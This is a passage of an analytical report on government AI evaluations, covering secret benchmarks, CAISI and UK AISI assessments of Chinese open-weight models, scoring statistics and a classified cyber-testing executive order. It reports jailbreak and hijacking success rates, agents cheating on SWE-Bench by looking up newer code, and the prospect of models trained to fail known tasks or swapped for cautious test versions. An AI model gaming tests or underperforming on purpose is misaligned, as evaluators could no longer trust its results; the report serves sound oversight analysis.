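A later trial did involve real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The account does not mention CAISI. The model was small and over a year old when Google announced the test in August 2026, so "frontier-class" is generous, but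 the trial showed that a large developer would accept the arrangement for a commercial product.

The parties don't have to trust the owner of the cloud computer, but they still have to trust its hardware. The attestation depends on keys built into the hardware, so a flaw in the chip could expose everything, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found such flaws in earlier secure hardware. They also warn that large models need many chips, and that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information. Anyone who relies on the attestation service also has to trust its operator, although any organisation could run such a service.

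Both owners also need someone who can inspect the test program's code, because a few hidden lines could copy the secret questions into the results. A small charity may have valuable data but no programmer to do this.

Attestation also can't establish that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A developer could supply a more cautious version for the test. One remedy would be to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and have an auditor compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service.

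### What outsiders can check when the questions are secret

The example model's scores show that outsiders can check quite a lot without seeing any test items. NIST published the formulas, the number of items and the confidence intervals. That is enough to work out that the model did worse than blind guessing in two tests and that the costs in the third look wrong.

Outsiders can't check whether the reference answers are right. If 5% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions were wrong, a perfect model would score only 95%, and outsiders couldn't tell that the test was at fault. Precautions against wrong reference answers vary. For the quantum test, four experts separately inspected every labelled chart. For genomics, NIST relied on earlier validation of the method and an expert's spot checks. The public safety specification says that people watched and labelled the videos, but gives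 no figure for how often they agreed.

Repeated submissions can also inflate scores on a secret test. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model to a 1,000-question test, each with a true accuracy of 60%. If their errors are independent, the best version can be expected to score about 62.4%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because similar models make similar mistakes. NIST's face recognition tests limit this by making developers wait four months between submissions, and AITE will need a similar rule as it grows.

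Secrecy is worth its drawbacks when the goal is to rank models. Contamination is hard to detect afterwards and affects some models more than others, while a wrong reference answer is the same for every model. The case for secrecy is weaker when somebody uses a score to claim that a model is good enough for a job. A hospital that wants to rely on the genomics result, for example, needs to know whether the images resemble its own. The same applies to other hidden tests, such as NIST's face images and PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark.

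NIST could meet much of this need without giving up secrecy. It could publish a few dozen sample items that it doesn't use for scoring, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a fingerprint of each test set at the start, so that it could later prove it hadn't changed the questions. The current sets are all labelled version 1.0. Once NIST replaces one, it could release the old version, if the data provider agreed, so that outsiders could check it for mistakes.

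## Published assessments of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI was publishing test results for named models well before AITE began. Since it took the name CAISI in June 2025, the centre has written full reports only on Chinese models, most of them open-weight. The tables in these reports include American models for comparison.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025 and compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals,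 the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In December 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical tasks. The improvement looks larger in the scores. Kimi scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on one of the two cyber benchmarks and about 7 points higher on each of the two maths benchmarks. It also scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford maths tournament, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

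The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, introduced an estimate of how far the model was behind the American frontier, which it put at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). Newspapers and politicians find this figure the easiest to use. Reports on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. On 17 September CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing models.

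The reports have become narrower. Both 2025 reports measured how often people had downloaded the models and how closely the models followed Communist Party talking points. The GLM-5.2 report covers neither, and the two latest assessments concentrate on cyber capabilities.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), describes the set-up in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat much of the work.

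CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights (its parameters) from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions and could not substitute a different model. However, the results may not hold for someone who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, where the company can add filters. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings.

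A badly configured model can score far below its ability. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other on a 2026 mathematics competition. This is a good check on the model but a weaker one for the agent tasks, because neither test depends on correct tool use. For CAISI's own maths benchmarks, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

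For agent tasks a model also needs a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. CAISI used the standard "ReAct" agent in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It limited each model to 1 million weighted tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. A token is a word or part of a word, and the weighting is

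weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The last term accounts for total input, which grows quickly because an agent rereads its history at every step. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 300,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens would use 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, just under the smaller limit.

Models given equal token budgets can cost very different amounts to run. A test run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model. The Chinese models might do better in a comparison at equal cost than they do in CAISI's.

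To measure capability, CAISI tested versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters a company runs around a model, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed in place. To measure safeguards and security, CAISI tested the American models with the filters on, as the public gets them. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 in either case, because someone who runs the model on their own servers would have none.

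This is a sensible design, but outsiders can't repeat the capability tests on the American models because the unfiltered versions aren't publicly available. A company choosing a model for security work should also expect the American models to refuse more often than their capability scores suggest.

GLM-5.2's safeguard results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused in ten agent tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone with the weights can remove the trained refusals, and CAISI didn't test copies altered in this way, so these results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

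### A private software test and a public one

The table gives the percentage scores from five of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
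| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber, public) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

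The ± figures appear to be standard errors. A score of 75.3% on the 489 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.753 × 0.247 / 489), or 2.0 percentage points, which matches the figure for GLM-5.2. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore about twice as wide, and GLM-5.2's true PortBench score could be from about 33% to 51%.

SWE-Bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs reported in public software projects. In PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public benchmark but by 36 on the private one.

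The private PortBench test helps check the developer's claims. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench the model did much worse than even the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60% in the May report.

Contamination is one likely reason for the difference, because the SWE-Bench problems and their solutions are public. NIST has also described how agents can cheat on them by looking up newer versions of the code. However, two American models also change order between the tests. Opus 4.8 scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, which is private. Contamination may affect American models too, or porting a whole program may take different skills from repairing one. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

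Outsiders can't check much about PortBench. In May, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description, but the July report has only two sentences on the benchmark and doesn't give the number of tasks, the languages or the number of attempts. It describes the score as the "maximum percentage" of hidden tests passed, which might mean the best of several attempts or the best point in a single attempt.

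The margin of error gives a clue to its size. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), so if CAISI calculated the standard error in the usual way, the number of tasks is at most

0.417 × 0.583 / 0.045² ≈ 120

That number is large enough to establish a gap of 36 points but too small to rank GLM-5.2 against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 2 points higher.

PortBench's questions are also less private from American developers than from Chinese ones, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services. If those services or the developers keep the questions, later American models could be trained on them. Contracts may forbid this, but the report doesn't mention any.

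A sceptical auditor can test CAISI's finding without using CAISI's tasks. The auditor could choose a few dozen little-known command-line programs, write hidden tests for them and run GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold and budget. If GLM-5.2 again did far worse than on SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's result would look sound.

### How many tasks become one score

CAISI combines the results from all its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

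*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A model whose ability, θᵢ, equals a task's difficulty, δⱼ, has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor.

CAISI scales its ratings so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On a harder task, where the first model has a 10% chance, the second has a 53% chance. In May, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14.

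Unlike a plain average, the method can compare models that took different tests and estimate missing scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive, for example, is partly an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

The main weakness of the overall rating is that it reduces each model's ability to a single number. GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and on three maths benchmarks, where both score above 95%, but is 19 points behind on PortBench. Because the gap varies so much, the rating depends on how much each subject counts. In May, CAISI weighted five subjects equally. One abstract reasoning benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, therefore counted as much as three maths benchmarks on which it was never more than 3 points behind. By July, CAISI had dropped the abstract reasoning benchmark and added ExploitBench.

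The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier far more than statistical error does. If GPT-5, which CAISI judged similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro, also scored about 800 points, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. At that rate, the confidence interval of ±28 points on DeepSeek's score corresponds to about two weeks of progress in either direction. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put its model level with American models that were two months old, while those CAISI chose put it eight months behind.

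CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by result. This is the right safeguard, but outsiders could only confirm the claim from a dated list of tests that CAISI had published beforehand.

### Kimi K3, rated on 41 tasks

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

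Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most severe outcome in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful public models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

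The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on their chart of overall cyber ability, with a warning that its confidence interval is wider because the estimate comes from ExploitBench alone. A simplified calculation gives a sense of how much wider. For *n* yes-or-no tasks of equal difficulty, the standard error of a model's ability is roughly

1 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

With 41 tasks and a 32% success rate, the standard error is 0.33 logits, or 58 points on CAISI's scale, which gives a 95% interval of about ±114 points. Adding the 285 CTF-Archive tasks would narrow the interval to about ±40 points if the success rate stayed the same.

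Even the wider interval doesn't account for the risk that a model's rank can depend on which cyber skill is tested, and ExploitBench measures only one. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but loses to it by 5 on CTF-Archive. A rating based on only one of these benchmarks would rank the wrong model first for about half of what a hacker does, and repeating that benchmark more times wouldn't reveal the mistake.

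### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the report of 17 July and 24% in the joint assessment published six days later. Neither document explains the change.

The 2.6-point difference could be due to chance. ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" for each of its 41 software flaws, 656 in all, so the difference is about 17 flags. If both scores had the standard error that CAISI gave for the first, 0.9 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The true standard errors may be larger than CAISI's figures. All four that it published for this benchmark match a calculation that treats the 656 flags as independent trials, each repeated three times. In practice, the flags are not independent, because a model that makes no progress on a particular flaw misses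 most of its flags together.

A different test set-up is at least as likely an explanation. In the July report, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench, allowed 300 messages per task and turned on a feature called AutoNudge. The joint assessment gives none of these details for its ExploitBench runs, some of which UK AISI may have carried out. UK AISI and CAISI also updated their page on 12 August without listing the changes.

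The discrepancy changes the gap between the two models but not their order. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points. Using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report instead gives a lead of 10.6 points, about a third more. Readers should compare scores only within one document, and CAISI could prevent the problem by adding a short note whenever a published score changes.

### How many months behind?

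An evaluator measures a model's lag by finding the first leading model that performed as well and counting the months between the two releases. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber ability.

AISI made its own estimate with different tests. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and ran each model ten times on the simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, as CAISI also found. On the network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

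That headline slightly overstates DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it came out. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underestimated them a little.

Private researchers have made similar estimates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

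| Source | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months (short tasks), almost 7 (network) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
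| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of the lag. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro counts up to 3 December, but the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. He compares it only with publicly available models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

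For general ability, CAISI's estimates of Chinese models' lag are longer than private estimates. This could be because CAISI uses unseen tests, or because its choice of tests favours American models. In cyber, however, its estimate of GLM-5.2's lag is at the short end of the range, which would be hard to explain if the centre were trying to make Chinese models look weak.

### Does politics decide what CAISI tests?

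It is reasonable to suspect that national interest influences CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. CAISI's duties include assessing foreign competition, and NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In the announcement of the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The benchmarks measured accuracy, cost and security, and their results could not establish that a hospital, for example, would be unwise to run a Chinese model on its own computers.

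The same announcement said that the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The relevant provision is about Communist Party talking points and censorship, so CAISI has read it broadly. The test CAISI designed for that purpose is one-sided. It scores every model, including American ones, on agreement with Chinese government positions, so a model would not lose points for repeating another government's propaganda.

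Critics also distrust the private benchmarks. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, ollin, thought the DeepSeek V4 results probably meant that the model was tuned for public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. ollin suggested that a Chinese-led evaluation might reach the opposite conclusion. An evaluator can bias a comparison without faking results, for instance by fixing set-up faults for some models and overlooking them for others.

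The scores only partly support this objection. ollin counted CTF-Archive as private, but CAISI lists it as public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on it too. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the abstract reasoning test, whose hidden questions belong to the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. PortBench is the only one of the three tests that CAISI alone controls. The Chinese models were also behind on the British cyber tests, which CAISI didn't design.

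Some of CAISI's decisions helped the Chinese models. It used Z.ai's own maths prompt and recommended settings, and checked its set-up against Z.ai's published scores. It has also published results that don't support Lutnick's argument. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Two months later it reported that known attacks had never hijacked GLM-5.2, although it had found DeepSeek's earlier models easy to hijack.

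CAISI's presentation of its results provides better evidence of bias. Its description of Kimi K2 Thinking undersold the scores in its own table. One chart in the DeepSeek V4 report sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside a panel of CAISI's, captioned as benchmarks on which the model lags behind American models. CAISI therefore selected that panel by result, though it may not have selected its whole suite that way. The full table a few paragraphs earlier includes the three maths tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all of them.

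The reports can still be useful because readers can ignore the adjectives and check most of the numbers. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report are public, as are the model's weights and the scaffold. Other governments have also begun to test the same models. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The safeguard results are harder to check because CAISI keeps its hijacking, cyber and biology questions private. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, which broadly supports CAISI's findings, but Anthropic competes with the model's developer.

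Open methods can't make up for reports that CAISI never writes. Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. Anyone can test open weights without permission, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while CAISI needs agreements with developers to test unreleased American models. But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint test of an American model with Britain, published when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight too, and CAISI used it only as a comparison. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the leading American open-weight model. CAISI could test it exactly as it tested GLM-5.2.

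## Pre-release tests and the classified cyber benchmark

Anyone can test an open-weight model once its developer has released it. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation, which CAISI has obtained since 2024 through voluntary agreements. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a second route to pre-release testing, led by national security agencies and built around a classified test of models' hacking ability.

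### What developers share, and with whom

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let it receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. A company that held back a model would therefore face no legal penalty.

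Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new duties. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may join the tests. These agencies also give feedback through TRAINS, the taskforce CAISI chairs. The taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

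The findings therefore go to the developer and a growing number of officials, but the public has no right to see them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or include all frontier companies. The government did not disclose the terms of the May 2026 agreements either, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported on 24 June that Meta still had not signed and that the White House was pressing it to do so.

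By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Only two full reports on American models are public, both from late 2024.

### The two public reports of 2024

CAISI and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic the findings before the release and published them on 19 November. The summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), which is not a meaningful difference.

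CAISI found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers also got past them routinely. In biology, the model sometimes outperformed human experts once CAISI gave it specialised software.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, published soon afterwards by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, cited the report's biology and safeguard results as evidence of "significant shortcomings". The institutes had been more cautious, warning that a developer may have other protections and that their results could not determine a model's risks on their own. Readers could compare the group's interpretation with the original report because the institutes had published the figures under the model's name.

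In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a longer technical report on OpenAI's o1. It contains much of what an auditor needs, including the agent's tools, the limit of 100 messages per attempt and the method for calculating error bars. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the same 40 challenges. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, and the best comparison model solved 35%.

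This measure, called Pass@10, suits hacking because an attacker can keep trying and can usually tell when an attack has worked. It can also make an unreliable model look capable. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would solve the task within ten attempts about 52% of the time. When CAISI averaged over single attempts instead, o1 scored 35% and its closest rival scored 30%.

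Even the ten-attempt result is weak evidence that o1 was the better hacker. The standard error of its score, using the report's method, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

This is 8 percentage points, nearly as much as o1's 10-point lead. In absolute terms, o1 solved 18 challenges and the other model solved 14. The report gives the results for each challenge, so a reader can check whether o1 solved everything the other model did plus four more, or whether each model solved some challenges that the other did not.

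The institutes also listed reasons their figures might be too low. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, and the testers had to adapt their software and rerun the tests in limited time. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) reviewed transcripts of the hacking tests, so national security agencies took part in pre-release testing long before the executive order. Their involvement did not prevent publication.

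### Executive Order 14409 step by step

By May 2026, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). CAISI was in a weak position to argue its case because its director, Collin Burns, had reportedly lost the job after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

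The order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave the main role to the security side. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days, in consultation with NIST and others. The text published by the White House sets out these steps:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
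2. **Threshold.** They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no figure. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order doesn't list NIST among the bodies to consult at this step.
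4. **Government access.** A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations to receive the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the government's window would open on 1 March at the earliest, two months before the public release.

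An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government two days and still comply. The o1 testers had to run their tests, repair the set-up and run them again, which is hard to do in two days.

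### How voluntary is it?

The order may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected in a post that this protects only part of the process: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer also cannot inspect or contest the benchmark behind the label.

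Koopman is right about the text. But in practice the NSA can't test an unreleased model without getting it from the developer, so an unwanted label is mainly a risk for models already in use. The order also attaches no penalty to the label.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. Forlini reported that it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on their security before they returned. That might make developers more hesitant to decline an invitation to share their next model.

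In August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported the exclusion. Early testing matters most for these models, because a company can add filters to a closed model after release, or withdraw it, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. CAISI can still test the weights after release, but that is too late to delay it.

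### Who does the testing

The NSA has great expertise in hacking, but it is also a customer for AI models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One noted that this could mean testing them or simply using them. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to study how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has a reason to measure the model's abilities accurately, but less reason to tell the public what it finds.

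CISA may struggle to act as a counterweight. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

Outside testers have no apparent role in the benchmark. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One researcher, Theo Bearman, doubted that government staff could keep up with the number of new models and proposed giving qualified outsiders access too. He also wanted the threshold to account for biological, chemical and other dangers. As written, the order would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen. CAISI can test for that danger under its own agreements.

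### What was finished by August 2026

The voluntary framework and the benchmark were both due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The statement does not mention the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework.

On 4 August officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini called the document a draft and said it was unclear whether it was final. Both accounts can be true if the White House had finished its own version but was still willing to change it. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House would show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

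| Part of the scheme | Status in August 2026 | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No public statement that it was finished | Classified under the order |
| Threshold | No public statement that it was finished | Classified, with disclosure to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Framework | Complete, according to a White House official | Participating companies, although the order doesn't classify it |
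| Trusted partners | None named | Unclear |
| Covered models | None named | Unclear |

On 12 August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House had not said when testing would begin. Kosiba's remarks on 27 August did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it. Companies were still sharing models with the government by other routes. Google, for example, said in July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

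The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In December, VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

### The case for secrecy

There are clear reasons to keep the test items themselves secret. A demanding hacking benchmark may contain working attacks or reveal which weaknesses the NSA considers most dangerous. Developers could also train on published items to inflate their scores. A company that wanted to avoid the label could instead train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

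Some results are sensitive too. Even in the open climate of 2024, the British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers also want protection for trade secrets and may not take part without it. The Congressional Research Service warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would be a target for hackers, which is a reason to limit who holds the information.

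These arguments are weaker for the threshold. A developer that knew the passing score might try to stay just below it, but this is hard to do accurately on a test it can't see. Companies also have to plan releases without knowing whether a model will qualify. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying systems.

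The agencies could also disclose how reliable the benchmark is without revealing its contents. Suppose it has 100 independent tasks and the threshold is 50 correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 45% should fall below the threshold, but it would reach 50 by luck about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 500, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. Publishing the number of tasks and the rule for repeated attempts would let anyone estimate how often the NSA mislabels models near the threshold, without telling an attacker anything useful.

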